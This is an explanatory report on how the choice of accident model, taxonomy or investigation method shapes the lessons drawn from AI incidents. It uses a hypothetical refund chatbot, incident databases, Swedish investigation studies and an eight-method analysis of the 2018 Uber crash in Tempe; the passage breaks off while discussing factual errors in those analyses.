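# How the choice of analytic framework shapes the lessons drawn from AI incidents

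## AI incidents and the people who analyse them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. For example, a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, a lawyer files a brief citing cases that a language model made up, or police arrest the wrong person based on a face-recognition match. Incident analysis is the work of recording such events, sorting them, explaining them and recommending changes. The practice comes from older industries, especially aviation, where investigators have kept shared records of crashes and close calls for decades. McGregor (2021), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, credits those records with much of the improvement in air safety and complains that AI companies, which had no such records, kept repeating the same mistakes.

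People who analyse AI incidents have to decide what counts as an incident, which categories to use and what kinds of explanation to accept for a failure. Those decisions can affect their conclusions.

A customer asks an online shop's support chatbot whether she can return headphones she opened six weeks ago. The chatbot promises her a full refund, although the shop does not offer refunds on opened headphones. She pays to post them back, the shop refuses to refund her, she complains loudly, and the shop asks three people to find out what went wrong.

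A machine-learning engineer reads the transcript, sees that the chatbot's language model produced a refund rule that isn't in the shop's policy, and recommends retraining the model. The head of customer support reads the same transcript, notices that no employee saw the promise before the customer did, and wants a person to approve any message that commits the shop to paying money. An auditor barely looks at the transcript and asks how the chatbot went live. He learns that nobody tested it on refund questions beforehand, and recommends a launch process that requires the refunds team to test and approve it.

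None of the three analyses contains a factual error, and a shop with enough time and money could adopt all their recommendations. But most organisations act on only the one or two items at the top of a report, so the order matters here, because each recommendation has a different drawback. The retrained model could still produce a false delivery guarantee later. Human review costs wages for as long as the chatbot runs. A stricter launch process does nothing about the chatbot already in use.

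McGregor's paper gives a milder example, with real incidents but imagined readers. An engineer building a self-driving car reads that a camera system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus, and concludes that safety tests must include such images. A risk officer at a social network reads that police arrested a user after translation software turned the user's "good morning" post into "attack them", and concludes that the network should label machine translations clearly. McGregor invented these readers to explain what a database is for, so they aren't evidence of how real readers behave. But McGregor assumes that people in different jobs will look for different things in a collection of incidents.

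### The vocabulary

McGregor, who began collecting cases in a spreadsheet in 2018, explained the choice of the word "incident" in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk to a US government workshop. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" excluded intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" did not describe events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific. Aviation uses "incident" more narrowly, for an event that raises the risk of an accident, which involves substantial damage or loss of life. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns somebody. In AI, "incident" covers both cases, at least for those who include near misses.

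A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The refund case would have been a near miss if a support worker had spotted the chatbot's promise and phoned the customer before she went to the post office. People disagree about whether near misses count as AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 counts only harm that has happened, while a California law of 2025 also covers one kind of event that only raises the risk of catastrophe.

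The term "AI system" is also ambiguous. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts the interfaces, data, human operators and organisational workflows around a model as part of the system, along with the model itself. On that reading, the engineer, the head of support and the auditor can all say that the AI system failed without settling which part of it failed.

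A contributing factor is a condition or action that helped bring an event about, without being singled out as the cause. The made-up refund rule, the missing review and the missing test could all count as contributing factors. A root cause is the factor at which an analysis stops and which the analyst treats as the origin of the event. An analyst can nearly always trace the causes further back. For example, nobody may have tested the chatbot on refunds because a manager had promised it in time for Christmas, and the analyst could then ask why the manager had promised that. A lesson is a general conclusion or recommendation drawn from one or more incidents. A postmortem is a written account of a failure and its causes, usually by the organisation that ran the system.

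In this report, "framework" means any definition, taxonomy, accident model or analysis method used to study incidents. A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for sorting incidents, causes or harms. An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen, such as that they start with a faulty part or result from poor supervision. An analysis method is a procedure, built on an accident model, for working out why an event happened. Analysts can use a framework without knowing it. The engineer in the refund case would probably deny having an accident model, but looked for a faulty component and stopped after finding one.

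### Who collects incidents, and who explains them

The AI Incident Database grew out of McGregor's spreadsheet and is now run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor co-founded. Anyone can submit a report, typically a news story or a court filing. Human editors then decide whether it describes a qualifying event and whether the database already has that event. McGregor counted 6,173 reports in May 2026. There are far fewer incidents, because editors file all reports of the same event under one incident number. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) added 148 incident numbers for May to July, reaching Incident 1618. The total number of incidents is close to 1618 but not exactly that, because editors sometimes retire duplicates.

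The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a collection about twelve times the size of the AI Incident Database. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 automatically gathered entries at the start of December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies events with some connection to AI. Language models classify these as incidents, hazards or unrelated events, then write the summaries and group entries that seem to describe the same event. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and the models apply the category broadly. On 2 December, for example, the monitor listed Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction as a hazard. Because the monitor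 includes such entries, its larger size doesn't mean it has found twelve times as much harm.

The AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) started in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*. It is now an open public-interest resource that accepts submissions from the public and covers controversies as well as harms. An undated notice, beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts it at more than 1,000 entries, a figure best treated as an out-of-date minimum.

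The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, 1,600 of them according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, and uses language models to label each by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that there are now too many reports for people to classify carefully by hand. It also warns that the models occasionally invent details and tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale. The tracker's figures have nevertheless appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report. Because the tracker's cases come from the AI Incident Database, finding the same trend in both does not independently confirm it.

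Most entries in these collections rest on public accounts, and the press seldom knows how a company built or approved its system. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that the companies themselves are the best placed to explain failures but among the least willing to write the explanations down, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see them. Many instead log user complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling any of it harm. McGregor bases this argument on experience and the state of liability law, not on a survey of companies, but the incentive is plausible. If it is as strong as McGregor thinks, the postmortems that reach the public come disproportionately from companies that judged the risk of publishing acceptable, so they are an unrepresentative sample before anyone applies a framework to them.

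The US National Transportation Safety Board sends specialist teams to carry out long investigations of transport accidents and publishes the findings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) treats its aviation records as the model of collective learning from failure. The board also examines AI when it is driving, as in its 2017 report on a car that collided with a lorry while under automated control. No equivalent body investigates a chatbot that invents a refund policy. Government institutes are beginning to take an interest, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted the workshop on AI incident management at which McGregor spoke in May 2026. But the reporting duties now in EU and Californian law cover only the most serious cases, and McGregor judges that the systems for collecting and analysing incidents on a large scale do not yet exist.

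### From event to lesson

Before an AI incident yields a lesson, people have to report the event, turn the report into a record, label the record, explain what happened, and recommend a change. Different people often do these steps without ever meeting.

An incident can be reported only if someone notices it, and automated monitoring misses many. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. In the refund case, detection depends on a customer being annoyed enough to complain. Reporting also depends on where collectors look. Atherton's batch for May to July 2026 contains a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton had come across reports of AI-generated videos around an election there, wondered what else the international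 press had missed, and worked backwards through the local coverage. The roundup explains this and warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such incidents happen in Kosovo, but readers who download the data without reading the blog post will not see the warning.

The refund case would probably qualify for the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a wrong answer nobody relies on is usually not an incident, but this customer relied on the answer and paid postage. An editor would write a description of about 500 characters and fill in the date, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed party and the systems involved. There is no standard field for how the shop approved the launch. Editors must also leave out speculation about motives and technical claims that the sources do not establish, which is sensible in a public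 archive. As a result, someone who reads a thousand such records, and doesn't go back to the underlying reports as the guide advises, will probably read about many chatbots and very few launch processes.

Labelling narrows the account of an incident further. One taxonomy might file the refund case under a type of technical failure and another under financial loss, and charts often show only the label. People can also apply the same taxonomy differently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that repeatedly refining one taxonomy's definitions and examples reduced these differences but never removed them.

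The available facts may not be enough to explain an incident. Paeth and colleagues point out that calling an AI system a cause of harm means claiming that the harm would not have occurred without it, and that alternative course of events never happened. Sometimes the evidence that would support the claim, such as the system's logs, no longer exists or never did. The analyst then relies on assumptions about how such incidents usually happen, and those assumptions are an accident model even if no one has written them down. The analyst bases recommendations on the resulting explanation and limits them to what the recipient can change.

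Not every analysis includes all of these steps. A company's postmortem may go straight from the event to the explanation, with no public record in between. A study of trends may go from thousands of labels to a policy proposal without explaining a single incident. Each step starts from what the previous one passed on, so a detail lost early stays lost unless somebody returns to the sources. Sidhu and colleagues point out that definitions affect what people monitor, report, classify and investigate. Other frameworks can also make a difference at any step, including those that happen before anybody thinks of themselves as doing analysis.

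### A weak claim and a strong one

It is harder to say how much difference the framework makes, and two claims about this are easily confused. The weak claim is that a framework affects what analysts notice. Some selection is unavoidable, since nobody can investigate everything about an event, and it need not be a fault. An investigator with a good framework looks where causes tend to be.

The strong claim is that frameworks bias lessons in a predictable direction. If it is right, a hundred analysts who applied a method that looks for faulty components to a hundred different incidents would tend to recommend fixing models, even when poor supervision or a rushed launch mattered more. Someone who knew the method could predict this tendency before reading any of the reports.

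Disagreement between analysts is enough to make the weak claim plausible. The strong claim also requires an independent account of what contributed to each incident, and a way to separate the framework's influence from that of the analyst's job, employer or budget. The refund case provides neither. The engineer may have recommended retraining because of an assumption about how accidents begin, or because it was the only remedy an engineer had the power to carry out.

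## How an accident model directs what an investigation finds

The engineer in the refund case assumed that accidents begin with a faulty part. People who investigate plane crashes, hospital deaths and factory injuries have used many other accident models, which fall into three broad families. The families are easiest to tell apart by the question each one leads an investigator to ask.

### Three families of accident model

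The oldest family of accident models treats an accident as a sequence of events. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, compared accidents to falling dominoes. *Learning from safety science* (Ebert, Schaltegger and colleagues, 2023) summarises the idea for people who study cybersecurity incidents. One cause sets off a chain of events that ends in harm, and stopping any event in the chain would prevent the harm. An investigator using this model works backwards from the harm to the first event, which is usually a broken part or somebody's mistake. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to human error, and *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) lists his work among the reasons investigators concentrate so much on workers.

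James Reason, a British psychologist, proposed a different model in 1990. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes people make on the day. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor equipment, which can go unnoticed for years. An investigator using this model asks which defences should have stopped the event and why each one failed.

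The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a method based on Reason's model, takes aviation investigators through four levels. They start with the pilot's own error, then look at conditions such as fatigue, then at poor supervision (a manager pairs two inexperienced aviators for a difficult mission), and finally at the organisation (a tight budget leaves crews short of flying time). These examples come from *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008).

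In the refund case, an investigator who treats an accident as a sequence of events would trace it back from the postage to the promise to the made-up rule, and would probably stop at the language model. An investigator who looks for failures in layers of protection would ask why neither testing before the launch nor human review afterward caught the promise.

Systemic models, the newest family, allow for accidents in which nothing broke. Jens Rasmussen mapped accidents by time and by level in a hierarchy, so that a regulator's decision years earlier can appear on the same chart as an operator's slip. Nancy Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Somebody has to keep a process within safe limits and needs feedback to do it, and the investigator asks why that control didn't work. Erik Hollnagel starts from ordinary work,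 in which people constantly adjust what they do to fit the conditions, usually with good results. An investigator who uses his Functional Resonance Accident Model (FRAM) asks how several of these adjustments combined to cause harm.

Suppose complaints about refused refunds go to the shop's warehouse, which has no way of reaching the team that runs the chatbot. The chatbot could promise the same refund every day for a month, and nobody able to stop it would find out. A systemic investigator would look for that missing connection, but because it isn't an event, an investigator who works back along the chain of events could easily overlook it.

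### What investigators look for and what they fix

Investigation manuals contain accident models too. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight manuals on how their writers thought factors combine to cause or prevent accidents, which kinds of factor they included, and which activities made up an investigation. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models. The best known is the Swiss cheese model, in which several causes, some of them hidden, combine, but each still leads forward to the harm. The factors in the manuals were generally people, technology, organisation and information.

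"What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009), a study of eight accident investigation manuals, concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions of its accident model. It also found that these causes typically became specific problems to fix, a pattern it calls "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix".

The eight manuals are good evidence of what investigators are supposed to look for, but weaker evidence of what they find, because people don't always follow manuals. All eight also shared the same type of accident model, so comparing them couldn't show that investigators with a different type would have found different causes.

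*What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), by the same three researchers, examines whether investigators fix what they find. It draws on interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators. They worked in health care, nuclear power, workplace safety and road, rail and sea transport, according to the later project report, *Olycksutredning och sedan* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012).

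Many of the investigators stopped their analysis at "preventable causes", meaning causes they could already see a practical remedy for. Their choice of remedies depended partly on which causes they thought most important, but also on how easily they could think of a concrete proposal and whether the organisation receiving the report would accept it. Some organisations objected to the cost or demanded a stronger justification. Others didn't want to follow the rules, or didn't think safety mattered much.

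Safety researchers often blame poor recommendations on biased thinking or politics. In these interviews, most of the obstacles looked more like the factors investigators find behind organisational accidents. The interviews can't establish how common each obstacle is, because they are 22 people's accounts of their own work, but they show that an investigator can find a cause and still recommend nothing about it.

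### Testing the argument

Both studies bear on an argument that many safety researchers accept:

1. Investigators have to select what to examine.
2. The investigator's accident model guides the selection.
3. Recommendations follow from what the investigator finds.
4. Therefore, the accident model shapes the lessons.

Investigators select what to focus on, even in very long investigations. In October 2010 a woman was recovering from heart-valve surgery in a Swedish university hospital. Her intensive care unit was running short of beds, so doctors moved her to another one for the night, where a nurse later found her lifeless. *One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares the reports of the three bodies that investigated. The hospital took 4 months and wrote 14 pages. The National Board of Health and Welfare, which regulated hospitals, took 24 months and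 wrote 18 pages. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which mostly deals with planes, ships and trains, took 33 months and wrote 81 pages. Yet the Authority used only four and a half pages to describe the event, and devoted three and a half of them to the last six hours or so.

The claim that the model guides the selection is harder to test. Wrigstad and colleagues had expected three bodies with such different jobs to find different causes, but the hospital and the Authority listed nearly the same ones, including a poor handover between staff, the lack of a clear routine for patients staying in another unit, and how staff handled the heart monitor. The Board, which was reviewing the hospital's work, followed the hospital's account. Every cause they named lay within the hospital and within those last six hours.

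Wrigstad and colleagues explain the agreement by a model that all three bodies shared, in which an accident is a departure from safe practice by somebody close to the patient. That may be right, but they also point out that the hospital's report is always a main source for the authorities that investigate afterwards, which could also explain the agreement. The three bodies may also have agreed because the handover really did matter most. The case is therefore consistent with the premise but only weak evidence for it.

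Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale in two years of railway accident reports from the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries. The boards emphasised equipment, physical processes and the actions of the people involved, and paid much less attention to organisations, regulators and government. They may have shared a narrow accident model, but the same pattern could arise if bent rails and missed signals are easier to document than a regulator's neglect.

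A researcher also cannot assume that investigators use the model in their manual. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 108 Swedish investigators and found that they differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. Two investigators who share a manual but disagree on that point might well look for different things. A better test would hold the event constant and change only the method, which is roughly what researchers did when they applied eight methods to one fatal crash.

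Heraghty, Dekker and Rae tested the next premise, that recommendations follow findings, in an experiment. On a building site, a 3.8-kilogram tool had fallen 16 metres through scaffolding and landed near workers without hurting anyone. The researchers gave 93 employees of construction companies one of three reports on this near miss and asked each for three recommendations. The first report, a lightly anonymised version of the original, told the story as a sequence of events and noted, among other things, that the workers had brought safety lanyards for their tools but hadn't used them. The second set out strengths and weaknesses in five areas, such as equipment and briefings. The third gave each person's account word for word.

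Readers of the original report aimed about 28% of their recommendations at the people involved, compared with 8% for readers of the strengths-and-weaknesses report and 5% for readers of the personal accounts. Only readers of the original report recommended punishment. They did so four times, and one wanted the "immediate dismissal" of the crew.

The experiment's main weakness is that the three reports differed in their facts as well as their style. Heraghty and colleagues reply that a report's style determines which facts get into it. This is a fair reply if the question is about whole frameworks, but a sequential report with more background might have worked just as well. Heraghty also wrote both alternative reports, so they may show those styles at their best. The report changed the mix of recommendations but was far from determining it, since readers of the original still aimed nearly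 three-quarters of their recommendations at equipment, procedures and other parts of the system.

The Swedish interviews show why the premise holds only in part. Cost, convenience and resistance all influence which findings lead to recommendations. They can also affect the findings themselves. If an investigator's stop rule (the rule for when to stop looking for earlier causes) is to stop at preventable causes, then what the investigator finds depends on which remedies are available. The accident model probably does shape the lessons, but it is one influence among several, and these studies don't establish how large it is. In an organisation with no money for changes, the budget may matter more than the accident model.

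### Difference, incompleteness and bias

People who say that a framework distorts an investigation may mean that the investigation's findings differ from someone else's, are incomplete, or are biased. Each of these complaints needs different evidence.

Two analyses can differ without either being wrong, as the engineer's and the auditor's did in the refund case.

Investigations can agree and still be incomplete because they all leave out a contributing factor, as the hospital case shows. All three bodies knew that the doctors had moved the patient because of a bed shortage, and the Board remarked that such shortages kept recurring. But none asked why Swedish intensive care units kept running out of beds. Wrigstad and colleagues favour systemic explanations, so they were likely to notice this kind of gap. Still, the patient would probably not have been moved if there had been enough beds,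 so the omission is hard to defend under any accident model.

For the strong claim, bias means a tendency to miss some kinds of factor more than others across many incidents. Suppose that of 100 chatbot incidents, 80 involved a fault in the language model and 80 involved a rushed launch, with many involving both. Analysts using one method find 40 of the model faults and 40 of the rushed launches. They miss half of each kind, so their method isn't biased towards either. Analysts using another method find 76 of the model faults but only 20 of the rushed launches. Their method is biased, even though it finds more factors in total (96 instead of 80). A company that counted their findings would conclude that model faults were nearly four times as common as rushed launches, when the two were equally common.

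Hollnagel and Speziali write that an investigation method "always will bias the investigation". Their example is that people doing a root cause analysis tend to look for definite causes, while people using the Swiss cheese model tend to look for latent conditions. This illustrates how a method affects what investigators look for. Showing bias would also require evidence that latent conditions mattered in accidents where root cause analysts reported none.

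### What to measure bias against

In real incidents nobody has a list of the true factors, and drawing one up would require a framework. Investigators may still be able to detect bias by comparing an analysis with several things that its framework didn't produce.

Later evidence can help show whether a framework has biased an investigation. In 1986 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the Chernobyl disaster mostly on operators who had broken the rules. In 1992 the same group revised its account and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including its control rods. The 1992 report also used a framework, but the facts about the control rods didn't depend on it. For AI incidents, logs or internal emails released in a lawsuit could provide similar evidence. A single correction shows that one analysis was incomplete, but repeated corrections in the same direction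 to analyses using the same method suggest bias.

Investigators can also look at whether similar events happen again. If the shop retrains its model and the chatbot then invents a delivery guarantee, the original analysis probably missed something. In the Swedish hospital, staff of the unit where the patient died reported 17 adverse events connected with heart monitoring between 2006 and 2012, which suggests the problem went beyond that one night. But recurrence only counts against an analysis if the organisation carried out the recommendations, and the Swedish interviews suggest that investigators often can't assume this. Checking for recurrence is also slow when events are rare, because they may not happen again for years whatever anyone does.

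Another useful check is whether a second method reveals a factor that the first cannot express. In the hospital case, the manufacturer examined the heart monitor and found no fault. The Board then concluded that the alarm was missing because nobody had entered the patient's pacemaker into the monitor. An investigator who must choose between faulty equipment and staff error has no category for a monitor that works as designed but is easy to set up wrongly. The Authority noted that the Swedish instruction manual was 366 pages long, but none of the three reports discussed how staff and machine worked together. An investigator using STAMP would have had an obvious place to include that interaction.

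Anyone can begin this last check before an incident happens, by reading a method's categories and asking what they leave out. But a method with more categories is not necessarily more accurate. Nobody has shown that the monitor's design confused those nurses that night. Wrigstad and colleagues say the investigators should have asked whether it did, and the answer might have been no.

### Frameworks also widen a search

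A defender of frameworks could accept much of this but reply that frameworks should be compared with the assumptions investigators make without one, which may be narrower. In cybersecurity, for example, Ebert and colleagues point out that people readily attribute a breach to "one bad click" by an employee. A formal method can push investigators beyond such explanations. An aviation investigator who has to fill in a section on supervision has to find out something about supervision. Since the 1990s the Swedish nuclear industry has used a method called MTO, for "man, technology, organisation", which requires equal attention to all three.

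The objection defeats any argument for investigating without a framework, but a list of prompts helps most with the things on it. Psychologists have shown people lists of possible reasons for a fault with some of the major ones removed. People should assign the missing reasons' share to "all other problems", but they don't assign enough. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirms that people who know more about the subject still make this mistake, though to a lesser degree. So adding "supervision" to a form probably leads investigators to consider supervision more often, and leaving out "launch approval" probably leads them to underrate it, even if the form has a box marked "other".

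A broad framework can also become narrow in use. Lundberg and colleagues describe the Swedish investigators' approach as broad and promising on paper, but often much more limited in practice. A later study found the same problem in organisations with excellent safety records, such as those that run air traffic control. *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) attributes such organisations' systematic failure to address certain issues to gaps in their methods and to the pressure of everyday work on the people using them. If a company gives its AI incident team a better form but no more time, the team's analyses may not improve.

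Hollnagel and Speziali surveyed 21 accident investigation methods and concluded that none was best for all conditions. A simple method may be enough for an injury on an assembly line, while an accident involving a whole nuclear plant, where one failure can quickly affect many other parts, calls for something like STAMP or FRAM. Using those on every minor incident would waste time. Hollnagel and Speziali suggest choosing a method by asking, for instance, whether the event was new, whether its consequences were out of proportion to what started it, and whether it stayed within one clearly defined part of the system.

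An investigator has to answer some of these questions before doing the analysis, and the answers may depend on the accident model the investigator already has. The engineer in the refund case would say the incident was confined to the chatbot, and would choose a simple method for finding faults in chatbots. The auditor would say the incident involved the whole launch process, and would choose a method that covered that process.

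## One fatal crash analysed by eight methods

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight methods to one crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. They were looking for a method that a British road-crash investigation body could use. The official investigation was still going on at the time, so readers can now compare the facts they used with a much fuller account.

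### The crash

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose investigators had the car's data and videos, gives the fuller account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental self-driving system was on its second lap of a test route. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene.

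The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. Uber's software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the lane next to the car's. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

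The software calculated that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking. This gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator during that second. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alarm and the software commanded a gentle slowdown.

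The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it about six seconds before the impact and looked up about five seconds later. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Uber had also removed other protections. The Volvo came with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. But Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank commands from two systems, so Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

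About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the videos, even though the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test or to explain how it would manage the risks.

### The eight analyses

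Stanton and colleagues drew a diagram or table of the crash for each method and judged how many of six levels the method covers, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom, through company management, to government at the top. AcciMap is the chart that grew out of Rasmussen's work on mapping accidents by level. STAMP-CAST is a procedure for analysing accidents with Leveson's STAMP, and HFACS is the aviation method based on the Swiss cheese model.

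| Method | What it represents | Result for the Tempe crash | What it leaves out or handles badly | Levels covered, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Decisions, actions and events at every level, joined by arrows | 19 actors; 39 decisions, actions and events; 21 recommendations | Gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice; the thinking behind decisions | 6 |
| STAMP-CAST | A hierarchy of controls, and the points where control or feedback failed | Failures at every level, mostly of control | Relationships that aren't hierarchical; complex human and organisational factors | 6 |
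| EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) | Three networks: tasks, information, and the people and equipment involved | "Broken" nodes: 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information, 5 of 19 people and objects | Simplicity: the diagrams can be hard to read | 5 |
| FRAM | Functions that people and machines carry out, and how these vary | 7 of 13 functions off normal | Government and regulators | 4 |
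| HFACS | Failures sorted into four levels, from unsafe acts up to the organisation | 12 failures, 3 of them in supervision or the organisation | Government and regulators, which have no level | 4 |
| Fault tree | Conditions that had to combine to produce the event | Three main branches: the crossing, the disabled braking, the operator's late reaction | Interactions between parts; continuous or simultaneous events | 4 |
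| Bow-Tie | Threats and defences before a hazard, recovery measures and consequences after it | Six threats that no defence stopped | Interactions between threats; policy and regulation | 3 |
| STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) | A timeline with a row for each actor | Events from the car leaving the garage to the emergency call | Workplace, management, regulators and government | 4 |

The methods differ most in how they treat Arizona's light rules. Uber had planned to test in California, but moved to Arizona after a permit dispute with California and encouragement from Arizona's governor. The AcciMap includes this history. The STAMP-CAST analysis records that neither the federal government nor Arizona had rules for testing automated vehicles safely. The fault tree ends at Uber's eight-hour shifts, and the HFACS table also includes nothing beyond the company. The STEP timeline starts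 at 9:14 p.m., when the car left the garage, long after Arizona had decided to allow testing. The Bow-Tie diagram includes laws as defences against intoxication and distracted driving, but nothing about permission to test.

The analyses agree much more on the immediate events of the crash. All eight include where Herzberg crossed, the disabled Volvo braking system and the operator's distraction, but they differ on who was responsible for the distraction. The HFACS table classifies watching a show on the phone as a "routine violation" by the driver. The STAMP-CAST analysis treats the phone use as something Uber's training failed to guard against. The fault tree traces it to long repetitive shifts, working alone and complacency about the automation. A manager might well discipline operators after reading only the HFACS table, but might change the shifts after reading only the fault tree.

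A fault tree joins conditions with "AND" gates when all of them had to be present, and with "OR" gates when any one would have been enough. The Tempe tree has only AND gates. If that is right, removing any of the three main branches would have prevented the crash, and the tree gives no reason to call one of them the cause. But the lower gates are doubtful. Stanton and colleagues attribute Herzberg's choice of where to cross to drugs, brick paving that looked like a path, small unlit signs and the direct route to a homeless shelter. Strictly, the AND gate means that she wouldn't have crossed there if the signs had been lit. Nobody has established that, and Stanton and colleagues write only that the combination was "probably" responsible.

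The FRAM analysis shows how a systemic method can end up producing a list of faults. FRAM is meant to start from ordinary work, yet most of the seven off-normal functions are things that Herzberg, the operator or the car failed to do, such as checking the road for traffic. Some of this may have been ordinary. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and the 18 operators caught with phones suggest that distraction wasn't unusual either. Stanton and colleagues probably couldn't have known this from their sources. A FRAM analyst with access to Uber would want to know what operators normally did on a quiet night shift.

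### Limits of the comparison

Stanton and colleagues recommend AcciMap, which ranked first or joint first on all four of their sets of criteria. Two of those sets come from Rasmussen, whose ideas AcciMap is built on. They are his six levels and his seven principles about how accidents happen, such as that people at several levels contribute to them. AcciMap meets six of the seven principles and FRAM only three. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's good score on the principles is perhaps unsurprising. Someone who preferred Hollnagel's view of accidents could probably write seven principles of which FRAM would meet more than AcciMap.

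An earlier account of the same study, Stanton's *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), includes the detailed ratings by three human factors experts. The experts rated the evidence for reliability (whether different analysts get the same result) and validity (whether the method finds the real contributing factors) as high for the fault tree and medium for AcciMap. They entered "not applicable" for five of the other methods. Stanton and colleagues call reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria. A reader who agrees has some reason to prefer the fault tree, despite its narrower view.

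The experts also rated what each method usually covers, which can differ from what the Tempe analysis contains. They credited EAST with five levels, but the 19 nodes in its network of people and equipment are the driver, the pedestrian and 17 objects or systems, including the brakes, the bicycle and the phone, with no manager or regulator. They credited STEP with four levels, although according to the study it leaves out workplace, management, regulatory and government factors, which would seem to leave only two.

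One team carried out all eight analyses, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from the habits of the people using it. Having one team could have made the analyses too similar, because the team could use what it learned from one method in the next, and EAST even begins with an AcciMap. Having one team could also have made them too different, because the study aimed to highlight differences between the approaches, which might have led the team to use each method only in its most typical way.

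Stanton and colleagues list recommendations only for AcciMap, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in lessons. The study shows that eight methods produce different pictures of a crash, but not that they lead to different changes. The AcciMap list also raises a doubt about counting recommendations. Ten of the 21 are for standards, laws or permits, and some of these repeat each other at neighbouring levels. "Develop new standards for vehicle automation" appears once for international bodies and again for national committees. An analyst filling in a chart with eight levels (Stanton and colleagues added two to the usual six) is tempted to write something for each of them.

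### The same wrong facts in several diagrams

Stanton and colleagues relied on news stories and the NTSB's four-page *Preliminary Report* (2018). Some of their facts were wrong, and the errors appear in several of the analyses.

They write that the road had no lighting. The Bow-Tie diagram therefore lists an unlit street as a threat, the STEP analysis describes the road as dark and unlit, and the AcciMap leads to a recommendation to improve the lighting. But there were six street lamps within about 600 feet of the crash, and five were working when the police arrived. The error didn't come from the *Preliminary Report*, which mentions the lighting but adds that Herzberg crossed in a section the lamps did not light directly.

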